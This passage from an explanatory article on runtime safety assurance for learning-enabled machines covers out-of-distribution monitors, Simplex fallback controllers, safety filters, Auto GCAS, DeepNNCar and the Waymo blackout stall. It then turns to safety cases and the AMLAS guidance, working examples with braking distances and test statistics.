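If the new input comes from the same conditions as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Five of those places trigger an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 5 per cent. This requires the 100 inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The result holds for any strangeness measure, so it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses. A monitor that assigned strangeness at random would also have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but would detect only 5 per cent of unfamiliar inputs.

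### Combining evidence over time

At ten inputs a second, a 5 per cent threshold allows about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because with 99 calibration inputs the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which still allows 360 an hour. Reducing false alarms to one an hour would take 35,999 calibration inputs, and the detector would then raise an alarm only for an image stranger than all of them.

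A better method is to look for runs of small p-values, for example by keeping a running score that starts at 1 and multiplying it by 0.5/√p after each input. A p of 0.03 multiplies the score by 2.9, and a p of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Under normal conditions p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the multiplier averages 1. The score is then a martingale, like the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets, and it has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, however many inputs arrive. Ten successive inputs with p = 0.03 raise the score to about 40,000, whereas one such input followed by nine with p = 0.5 leaves it at 0.13.

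The multiplier is one case of the general form εp^(ε−1), with ε = 0.5. The best ε depends on how small the p-values are, which nobody knows in advance, so Cai and Koutsoukos average the score over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies similar mathematics to a different question, whether a learned barrier certificate still meets its conditions in use. A barrier certificate is a function of the machine's state that engineers use to argue that the machine will stay within safe limits. Its monitor keeps the probability of a false alarm below a chosen level for a whole episode of operation instead of for each input.

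A gambler who makes fair bets of this kind for hours usually ends up almost broke. The score after an hour of normal driving is so close to zero that even a long run of strange images can't raise it to the threshold in time. Practical monitors therefore forget old evidence. Cai and Koutsoukos's SVDD monitor uses only the last few frames, for example 20. Their autoencoder monitor makes several reconstructions of each frame, computes a score M from them, and feeds it into a cumulative sum:

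S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log M(t−1) − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. In one version, δ was 6 and τ was 156. If log M is 20 for a series of strange images, S rises by 14 per frame and passes the threshold after 12 frames. A single strange image adds 14, which normal frames soon cancel. However, a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, so the lifetime limit of 1 per cent no longer applies.

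### Rain in a simulator

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both monitors on the simulated emergency braking system that Karsai and colleagues describe. The network that estimates distance was trained on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20, and its average error in tests was 0.56 metres. Another 2,040 images were used for calibration. The rain stayed at 20 or below in 108 runs and rose above 20 during the approach in 92. In one of those 92 runs, the distance error reached almost 11 metres and the car hit the one in front.

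The table includes results from *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), which added saliency maps. These maps give more weight to the parts of an image that most affect the component's output.

| Monitor | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Missed in 92 rainy runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions | 0 | 0 | 0.93 s |
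| The same, with saliency maps | 0 | 0 | 1.17 s |
| SVDD, last 20 frames | 0 | 0 | 0.66 s |
| The same, with saliency maps | 0 | 0 | 0.72 s |
| SVDD, last 20 frames, lower threshold | 1 | 0 | 0.60 s |

The autoencoder's scores for normal and rainy frames overlapped by about 32 per cent, so a threshold on single frames would have caused many errors. Combining evidence across frames with a cumulative sum avoided almost all of them.

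These results are less conclusive than the zeros make them look. A run lasts about seven seconds, so the 108 normal runs amount to about 13 minutes of driving. By the rule of three, no false alarms in that time is compatible with a rate of up to 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for thresholds that gave short delays and few false alarms, apparently on the same 200 runs, which would make the results look better than they would on new runs.

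At 97 km/h, a car travels 18 metres during a delay of 0.66 seconds. Part of this delay is harmless, because it was measured from the moment the rain setting passed 20, and rain only slightly heavier than in training hardly affected the distance estimates. Computing time also limits which monitors can be used. The SVDD monitor needed about 2 milliseconds per frame, while the autoencoder needed 37 milliseconds with ten reconstructions and 75 with 20. A new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds, so the autoencoder could not keep up when it used 20 reconstructions.

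### A person among aeroplanes

Heavy rain is fairly easy to detect because it changes nearly every part of an image, whereas an unfamiliar object changes only a small part. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a test of detecting unfamiliar objects in airport photographs from Boeing. The training and calibration images showed only aeroplanes and ground vehicles. The test set had 3,249 images of these and 1,135 of people, whom the monitor was supposed to flag as new.

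The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85. This is the probability that a randomly chosen image of a person gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen image of an aeroplane or vehicle. A perfect monitor would score 1 and random guessing 0.5. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the aeroplane and vehicle images would detect only about 43 per cent of the people. The test used separate photographs, so the monitor couldn't accumulate evidence over a sequence. In a car approaching a mattress, it could combine evidence from many frames, which would help if the mattress looked strange in most of them.

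### Successive frames are not independent

The gambling argument assumes that the p-values are independent, but video frames a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical. Suppose a car passes an unusual but harmless lorry, and ten almost identical frames each give p = 0.03. The monitor counts the same evidence ten times, multiplying ten scores of about 2.9 to reach about 40,000, when the evidence justifies only about 2.9. About 3 per cent of normal scenes are at least this strange, so false alarms would be common.

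Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values in the SVDD window may not be independent. They argue that frames in a short enough window differ mainly by random noise, which would make them roughly exchangeable with one another. But this would not make them exchangeable with calibration images collected from many different runs. In their measurements, the average correlation between strangeness scores fell below 0.1 only over spans of more than nine frames.

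Making several reconstructions of one frame doesn't avoid the problem either, because they all share whatever is odd about that frame. In one normal run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, which lowered the p-values until the car had passed the sign. The threshold prevented a false alarm, but no theorem guaranteed that it would.

Some ways of combining p-values remain valid no matter how the p-values depend on each other. One is to double their average, but this makes the monitor lose most of its sensitivity. Ten p-values of 0.03, for example, combine to 0.06, which doesn't trigger an alarm at the 5 per cent threshold. A Vanderbilt dissertation, *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning Enabled Components*, compares several such rules for sequential data. It also proposes getting another input from the sensors when a prediction is doubtful, which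 helps most if the new input differs from the last one.

### Unusual inputs that do no harm

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would raise many unnecessary alarms, because an unusual input does not always cause a failure. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their monitors on a driving network that attackers could mislead by painting black lines on the road. The monitors flagged the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them.

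Lin, Dutta and colleagues found the same thing in a textbook control problem (*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, 2025). They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the strength of gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new settings, the motion was very unlike anything in training, yet the network kept the pole upright, so stopping the cart in those cases would have prevented no failures.

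Lin and colleagues therefore propose predicting the safety violation itself. Their monitor predicts a machine's next five states from its last five, then computes the clearance, which is the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus the distance the machine must keep. It raises an alarm if the clearance is less than a margin that allows for prediction errors. For a small car in a hallway, the required distance was 0.3 metres.

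The margin adapts to the machine's surroundings. The monitor sets it from recent errors so that it should be too small in a fraction δ of cases, and updates δ after each prediction:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + 0.005 × (0.1 − e(t))

Here e is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers δ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises δ by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so in the long run the margin is too small 10 per cent of the time. This holds even if conditions change and successive inputs are dependent, so the exchangeability objection does not apply to this long-run rate.

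However, the share of misses can take many steps to settle near 10 per cent. After T steps, the theory limits it to 10 per cent plus 21/T. A hallway run lasted at most 200 steps, and at 200 steps the limit is still 20.5 per cent. The misses can also cluster at the worst moments. Lin and colleagues saw their measured rates drop suddenly where the car reached difficult places such as sharp corners.

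They also retrained the predictor on runs where it had made large errors. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and the second is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Unfamiliar condition | No margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway car, 5 of 21 laser beams missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
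| Hallway car, noisy laser readings | 79%, 97% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race car, up to 5 other cars instead of 1 | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

With laser beams missing, the adaptive margin alone still failed to predict 44 per cent of the violations. Most of the improvement came from retraining, but that used runs with the same fault, so the condition was no longer new. The middle column is therefore the better guide to performance when a fleet first meets a problem, and the last column is a fair estimate for the second time. The monitor also received the exact positions of the car and every obstacle, so these experiments don't cover a pedestrian whom the camera network has missed.

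Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, allow for imperfect sensors. In one of their examples, an aircraft is approaching a runway with vehicles nearby, and the decision whether to abort the landing has to be based on camera images. Their monitor learns a model of how such situations develop, with a range for each probability instead of a single value. If the probability that a waiting truck drives onto the runway is between 1 and 5 per cent, the monitor uses the value in that range that makes the overall risk highest. As long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges, its risk estimate is never lower than the best estimate possible from the same sensor readings.

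Skurka and colleagues report that, given the same amount of data, these monitors were safer and more accurate than classifiers trained to predict violations directly. But engineers have to list the possible states and the transitions between them. As in robust control, the guarantee covers every case in the set they specify, but no others.

### Familiar conditions with poor results

A component can also do badly in conditions that its training data included. A monitor calibrated on images with plenty of fog will not flag fog as unusual, even if the pedestrian detector rarely works in it. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) addresses this gap by tracking performance rather than detecting unusual inputs. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate record of successes and failures for each. The records can come from tests or from "shadow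 mode", in which the component runs in a vehicle without controlling it.

The estimates come from simple counts:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1)/(successes + failures + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(successes + failures + 2)

With no data, the success rate is 50 per cent and the uncertainty is 1. Herd and colleagues applied this to YOLOv12, a recent object detector, using the people in 10,000 street images.

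| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure of 65.3 per cent is badly wrong for fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector missed 17 of 22 people. That is too many to attribute to chance if the 22 cases are independent, but they may not be, since several people can appear in one image. The detector also missed the only example of a truck in fog at night. For that condition, the formula gives a success rate of 33 per cent with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is a sensible way to record that almost nothing is known.

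The software may also be unable to identify the current situation with certainty. If it assigns rain a probability of 80 per cent and the detector fails, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. Systematic mistakes in identifying the situation distort the estimates more. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic, and even a few misfiled results had a visible effect because the fog record was so short.

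CUBICS counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as one directly in front of the car. It also gives old results the same weight as new ones, although a component's performance can drift. Each added property multiplies the number of situations, so in a realistic design domain many records would be nearly empty. Herd and colleagues say that CUBICS cannot account for situations nobody listed. It therefore complements a strangeness monitor, which can respond to a mattress on the road without having a category for it.

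### The assumption nobody can check in advance

For any monitor that flags unusual inputs, the most dangerous case is an input that looks ordinary but that the component gets wrong. For example, the network that steered the underwater vehicle could misjudge the vehicle's distance from an unusually thick pipe without triggering the monitor. Black ice can also look like wet asphalt to a camera.

The National Academies committee warns that nobody can check before deployment whether the training data vary enough for novelty detection. The monitor is itself a learned component. SVDD trains a network to map all the training images to one point. If some property never varied in those images, the training does not determine whether a change in it will move an image away from that point. Engineers can test the monitor with rain, fog and painted lines, but such tests cover only the novelties that somebody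 thought of.

The committee's remedy is an "outer loop" that runs after deployment. The system detects novelties, engineers work out what they are, and the developers collect data on them and retrain the component. This reduces the number of unfamiliar situations, and the same records can help keep the safety case up to date. But the loop begins with a detection, so it can't correct an error that no monitor flagged. To find those errors, engineers need an independent source of truth, such as radar recordings that show an obstacle where the camera network reported an empty road.

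## Handing control to a simpler, verified controller

An alarm helps only if something safe can take over from the learned component. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method for linear inequalities), which control researchers developed in the 1990s for upgrading software on a running plant. A capable but unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches control to a simpler fallback controller when necessary.

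Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues explain in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) that engineers then have to verify only the fallback and the decision module. The network can be too large for any verification program, and developers can retrain it without repeating the proof. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues add in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers still need some confidence in the capable controller, because the arrangement only supplements that confidence.

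### The recoverable set

The decision module must hand over control while the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

A state is recoverable if the fallback, taking over immediately, would bring the machine to a safe resting state without breaking any safety limit on the way. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define the set of such states as

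R = { x₀ in C : x(t) is in C for all t from 0 to T, and x(T) is in S₀ }

Here x₀ is the state when the fallback takes over, and x(t) is the state t seconds later. C is the set of all states that break no safety limit, such as those in which the car touches nothing. S₀ is the set of resting states, in which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely, and T is the time allowed to reach one. For a car braking toward a stationary obstacle, S₀ contains the states in which the car has stopped before hitting it.

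### Switching at 13 metres a second

Suppose a car is travelling at 13 m/s, its brakes act half a second after a command, and the decision module checks the state every 0.1 seconds. If the module leaves the learned controller in charge, it can't intervene until the next check. It therefore has to work out whether the fallback could still stop the car if it took over 0.1 seconds from now. With the stopping-distance formula from earlier and a friction coefficient that may be as low as 0.2, the free road needed is

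13²/(2 × 0.2 × 9.81) + 13 × 0.5 + 13 × 0.1 = 43.1 + 6.5 + 1.3 ≈ 50.9 metres

The module must switch when the distance is below 50.9 metres. If the friction coefficient is known to be at least 0.5, the braking distance falls to 17.2 metres and the threshold falls to 25.0 metres.

When a check succeeds, the car will still be recoverable at the next one. If that one fails, the fallback takes over from a state the previous check already covered. This holds whatever the network commands, as long as the prediction allows for the worst effect those commands could have in 0.1 seconds. If the network can make the car accelerate at 3 m/s² for that time, the first threshold rises to about 53 metres.

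### What caution costs

With 50 metres of free road, the robust design from the earlier braking example limited the car to 13.1 m/s. With a learned controller and the switching rule above, the limit is 12.9 m/s, because the rule needs an extra 0.1 seconds. Even if the network correctly classifies the road as dry asphalt, on which 24.4 m/s would be safe, the fallback brakes whenever the car exceeds 12.9 m/s.

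Assuming a coefficient of at least 0.5 raises the limit to 19.4 m/s. But the evidence for 0.5 can't come from the network, because the guarantee would then depend on the unverified part. If the coefficient is only 0.2, a car travelling at 13 m/s that switches controllers 25 metres from the obstacle hits it at about 36 km/h.

A limited fallback also causes needless interventions. Suppose the network is steering round a parked lorry into an empty lane, while the fallback can only brake in a straight line. The module intervenes because braking would soon be too late, although the car was never going to hit the lorry. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the caution in such systems to judging safety by what the fallback can do. They describe an algorithm called gatekeeper that searches for the latest moment at which the fallback could take over, for example once the car is in the empty lane.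 They prove that it lets the learned controller continue wherever the one-interval check would, but it must predict that controller's behaviour over a longer period.

Another remedy is to have several fallbacks. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) compares stopping with swerving and finds that each can keep the car safe in some states where the other can't. At 13 m/s and a friction coefficient of 0.2, stopping takes 43 metres, but moving 2 metres sideways takes only about 19 metres if the tyres use all their grip for turning. The car can therefore still swerve when it is too late to stop, provided that the next lane is empty. A system that checks both manoeuvres can recover from any state where at least one of them works.

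### Altering the command as little as possible

Abrupt switching can itself do harm. Ramakrishna and colleagues cite a study of pacemakers in which a jump between two controllers, from 65 to 120 heartbeats a minute, could make a patient dizzy. A safety filter instead changes an unsafe command only as much as necessary. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all u in U, subject to db/dt + αb(x) ≥ 0

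where u_nom is the learned controller's command and U is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out. The function b is a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The constraint limits how fast b may fall, and the limit tightens as b approaches zero. In the simplest version, α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses.

For the car, leave out the reaction time and let b be the free road minus the braking distance, d − v²/(2μg). The constraint then becomes a ceiling on acceleration:

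u ≤ μg(αb/v − 1)

With v = 13 m/s, μ = 0.2 and α = 1 per second, the ceilings are:

| Free road | b | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 26.9 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 60 m | 16.9 m | 0.6 m/s² |
| 50 m | 6.9 m | −0.9 m/s² |
| 43.1 m | 0 m | −2.0 m/s² (full braking) |

At 60 metres, a command to accelerate at 0.3 m/s² passes unchanged, while a command for 2 m/s² is reduced to 0.6 m/s². The car slows smoothly but starts braking earlier than it would under a switching rule. Doubling α delays the intervention, so at 50 metres the car may still accelerate very slightly.

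Few machines have such a convenient formula for b. Kim and colleagues describe a version that simulates the fallback and uses the smallest safety margin along its path, so the fallback affects the constraint without taking control. Sometimes no available command satisfies the constraint, for instance if the obstacle appears only 30 metres ahead. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore says a filter needs its own fallback for when the optimisation fails, as well as up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds.

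### Pulling up before the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used on F-16 fighters since 2014, has a human pilot in the role of the learned controller. The software repeatedly predicts the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path would enter the buffer, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

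Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved an aircraft over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio when the system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. But the laboratory helped develop the system, and the number of saves doesn't give a failure rate without the number of crashes the system failed to prevent.

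The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Pilots can turn the system off, and one said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an activation counts as nuisance-free if it comes within the last 1.5 seconds in which the recovery manoeuvre would still work. By then an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system prevents almost nothing the pilot wants to do.

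This is close to an ideal case for Simplex because the ground doesn't move, engineers know how an F-16 responds, the air above is usually empty, and the system doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image. But it needs accurate data about the aircraft's orientation. If the navigation unit failed, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground, so it stays off when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

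### DeepNNCar

DeepNNCar is a much harder case. Ramakrishna and colleagues at Vanderbilt blended the commands of two controllers on this one-tenth-scale car, which cost $518, carried a webcam and a Raspberry Pi computer, and drove around indoor tracks made of blue tarpaulin. They based its learned controller on NVIDIA's DAVE-2, added the car's speed as an input, and trained it on 6,000 images from two tracks.

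The fallback used hand-written lane detection, applied separately to the left and right halves of the image. If it found both lane markings, it steered straight ahead. If it found only one, it turned the wheels 30 degrees, and if it found neither, it issued a stop signal. It correctly identified the type of track segment in 89.6 per cent of 3,000 test images.

Nobody had verified this fallback, and it was safer than the network only at low speed. Up to 0.35 m/s it left the track at most about once in ten laps. At 0.65 m/s it left the track ten times in the curves, against eight for the network. Ramakrishna and colleagues concluded that they couldn't simply switch to it, and mixed the two steering commands instead:

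steering = W × (network's command) + (1 − W) × (fallback's command)

A program trained by reinforcement learning set the weight W and adjusted the speed. Its reward was the car's speed multiplied by (1 − t), where t was 0 if the lane detector found both markings and 0.5 if it found one. If the detector found neither, t was large enough to make the reward strongly negative. The program learned to set W to about 0.95 on straights and 0.80 in curves.

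In ten laps at 0.65 m/s, the car left the track three times with the learned mixture and eight times with the network alone. Ramakrishna and colleagues report 60 per cent fewer departures with the mixture, at a higher average speed of about 0.4 m/s. The counts are so small that, if the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the mixture would occur about one time in nine. The counts also come from the track on which the program had learned the weights.

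Even if the improvement is real, the mixture doesn't offer the protection that Simplex does. The mixing rule, which Simplex would require engineers to verify, is itself learned. In early runs it sometimes chose wrongly in states it had not explored, and the car left the track. The fallback's share of the steering was also typically only 5 to 20 per cent. With W = 0.80, if the network mistakenly steers 30 degrees left and the fallback steers 30 degrees right, the mixture still steers 18 degrees left.

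The car had no sensor for its position on the track, so the team could not check whether the car was in a recoverable state. The reward relied on the lane detector for this information, and the detector failed when bright light reflected off the tarpaulin. Such a reflection could cause errors in both the fallback and the mixing rule, and perhaps in the network too, since all three depended on the same camera. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend the method only for limits that can be broken occasionally.

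### A fallback needs something to see with

The braking example assumed that the length of free road was known. If a camera network misses a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and reports 200 metres of free road, the decision module compares 200 with 50.9 and leaves the learned controller in charge. The proof about the fallback is still correct, but the fallback never brakes. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for machines that use foundation models, and acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the scene description that the other software relies on.

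One solution is to give the fallback its own sensors. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that always keeps a second plan ready for reaching a safe region using only a separate set of measurements. A car built this way would limit its speed so that it could always stop using only radar and wheel sensors. It would still need an alarm for camera network failures, and at 13 m/s an alarm delay of 0.66 seconds would add 8.6 metres to the free road it needs.

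Perception often has no simple substitute. Hand-written pedestrian detectors miss far more people than modern networks do, so switching to one would make a car less safe. Radar can detect an object in the road without identifying it, which may be enough for emergency braking, but it can't show whether a traffic light is working or whether a driver at a junction is giving way. The usual last resort is then a human operator.

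### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis have such a fallback. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go and wait for a response. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker advises the car but does not drive it.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Three days later, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. At a regulatory hearing in January, the company refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

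Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. In more than 96 per cent of cases the car drove on by itself, and in the rest staff or emergency workers retrieved it. Requests began to pile up at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at 5.55 pm.

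City records partly support this account. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports at least 63 retrievals, which matches the remaining 4 per cent. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably misread the number of stops, 1,593, as the number of cars, because only 829 cars were in the area.

Waymo disclosed less about the harm in its filing. It said it could not speculate about the experience of emergency crews and mentioned two cars that they had to move. Yet its representative had already told the January hearing that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". According to the SFCTA, at least three cars did so, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic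 or how many remote workers it had per car. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can check its explanation of the backlog.

The explanation is plausible, because a queue can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute and cars send 50. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. The cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, pointed to pictures of robotaxis doing this and suggested that treating each car as independent makes such a jam hard to clear.

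In the notation of the recoverable set, the error is in S₀. Waiting at a junction is a reasonable resting state for one car on an ordinary evening, but not when hundreds of cars may do the same and an ambulance needs to get through. A collision check would not detect this problem, because a stationary car doesn't run into anything. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that research on switching and filtering has focused on such checks, and proposes also checking whether the vehicle can still complete its task.

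Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Better information lets the rule be less cautious, as a reliable friction measurement would for the braking car. The company also now gets an alert when requests about dark signals surge. Shane Gusman, a union leader quoted in Fortune (2025), warned that wildfires, floods and earthquakes also disrupt California's power and roads. Both changes should help if such a disaster puts out the traffic lights, but neither deals with a flooded road where the lights still work.

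## Arguing for approval and keeping the argument valid in service

Tests, proofs, monitors and fallbacks each deal with part of the risk, but somebody still has to decide whether the whole machine may operate. Developers usually present their argument for approval in a safety case, which an assessor then checks for faults.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this shuttle bus is acceptably safe on this route". The developer divides the claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test record, a proof or an inspection to support it. The case states its assumptions, such as the minimum road friction, and its context, such as the operational design domain. A good case also lists the known doubts, which safety engineers call assurance deficits.

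Many developers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for the claims and lines leading to the evidence. The drawing shows the steps between evidence and claim. An assessor may accept that a detector found all 3,000 people in a test but still doubt that it will find people on the route, perhaps because the test took place in June.

### A case for a shuttle bus

Suppose a driverless shuttle runs on a fixed route by day at up to 30 km/h. A camera network looks for people, a radar provides a second channel, and either can trigger the brakes. The developer claims the shuttle will hit at most one person per million encounters, where an encounter means someone is in its path and it still has enough room to stop.

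The developer first works out how far away the detector must report people. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, braking from 30 km/h takes 8.8 metres. The shuttle covers another 4.2 metres in the half second before the brakes act, and 1.7 metres in the 0.2 seconds the software needs to confirm the detection. The total is 14.7 metres, so the detector has to report people at 15 metres.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weak point |
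|---|---|---|
| Reporting people at 15 metres is early enough | Stopping-distance calculation | Wet leaves or ice can push friction below 0.4 |
| The test data represent the route | Recordings of 108 combinations of lighting, weather, concealment and posture | They vary only in properties that somebody listed |
| The camera network misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss | The same 40 actors appear throughout |
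| The radar misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | The same encounters, without a miss | Nobody stood beside a metal fence, whose echo can hide a person's |
| The camera and radar miss different people | They work on different physical principles | No test measures how often both fail |
| The evidence will still apply next year | Monitor alarms, incident reports, brake checks | A near miss that triggers no alarm leaves no record |

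The evidence about the camera network may be the weakest in the table. If the 3,000 encounters were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the miss rate. But if detection depends mostly on a person's build and clothing, the test contains closer to 40 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 7 per cent.

The claim that the two channels miss different people matters most, because it justifies multiplying two miss rates of one in 1,000 to get one in a million. If 5 per cent of one channel's failures were shared by the other, there would be about fifty times as many collisions as claimed, as in the earlier two-channel calculation.

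More testing is one remedy. The developer could also lower the top claim to one in 10,000, which 30,000 varied encounters without a collision would support directly, or make the shuttle drive more slowly. At 20 km/h, the detector only has to report people at 8 metres, where they look almost twice as large in the image.

### Confidence in the argument

It is hard to tell from such a table how much the weak points matter together. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, examine doubt about the argument itself, which they call assurance uncertainty. They describe a 2011 proposal by Hawkins and colleagues to write two arguments. The safety argument links claims to evidence without expressing any confidence in them. The confidence argument then deals with the places where the safety argument could fail:

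- the context, for example whether the design domain matches the real route
- the evidence, for example whether the test equipment recorded every miss
- the inference, for example whether the developer may multiply the two miss rates

For each of these, the developer gives grounds for belief, lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are small enough to accept.

Burton and Herd also use a scale by the economist Sheila Dow, which runs from uncertainty that can be quantified well to uncertainty that can't be quantified at all. For the shuttle, chance variation between encounters is the easiest to quantify, followed by the uncertainty in the miss rate, which is given as a confidence interval. It is harder to quantify whether the evidence is complete enough for that interval to mean anything, and the problem with the 40 actors is of this kind. Hardest of all is the possibility that the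 developer has misunderstood the structure of the problem. For example, people expect the shuttle to slow down for a child about to run into the road, but an "encounter" begins only when someone is already in its path. Burton and Herd call such a difference between what people intend and what they specify a semantic gap.

Running the test ten times longer with the same actors would narrow the confidence interval and leave the larger doubts untouched. A rough calculation shows how much those doubts can matter. Suppose an assessor sees a 10 per cent chance that the camera and radar always miss the same people, in which case the shuttle would hit one person per 1,000 encounters. The average over both possibilities is

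0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the claim. Almost all of this comes from the doubt about the argument. Improving the claimed rate to one in a billion would hardly change it.

The 10 per cent is a guess. Burton and Herd note that formal methods for combining confidence values also involve uncertainty and subjective judgement, because someone has to supply the values. They conclude that a case needs both numbers and qualitative reasoning, and that developers have to keep refining it after deployment. Their paper is conceptual and contains no evidence that cases written this way predict accidents better. They acknowledge that the industry has not agreed on which methods are sufficient.

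### AMLAS

In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a more practical guide, Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It describes six stages for developers to follow and provides a template for the part of the argument that each stage should produce.

The first stage sets the scope from the safety requirements of the whole machine and its design domain. In the second, the developer turns these into requirements for the learned component, such as reporting people at 15 metres. The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The remaining stages are training, verification on data kept apart from development, and integration into the machine. A problem at any stage can send the developer back to an earlier one. For example, if the radar misses people beside fences, the camera network may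 need a stricter requirement.

Burton and Herd point out that the guidance stresses that safety considerations are meaningful only within the wider system. A miss rate of one in 1,000 may be acceptable in a shuttle with a good radar and unacceptable in one without.

AMLAS organises the evidence, but the developer must decide how much is enough. In 2021, Burton and colleagues built what Burton and Herd consider a convincing case for a learned function. However, the team had chosen a simple function and a simple type of model, and could determine the relevant properties with high certainty. Whether anyone can build a convincing case for camera-based obstacle detection is still in dispute.

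### Learning assurance in aviation

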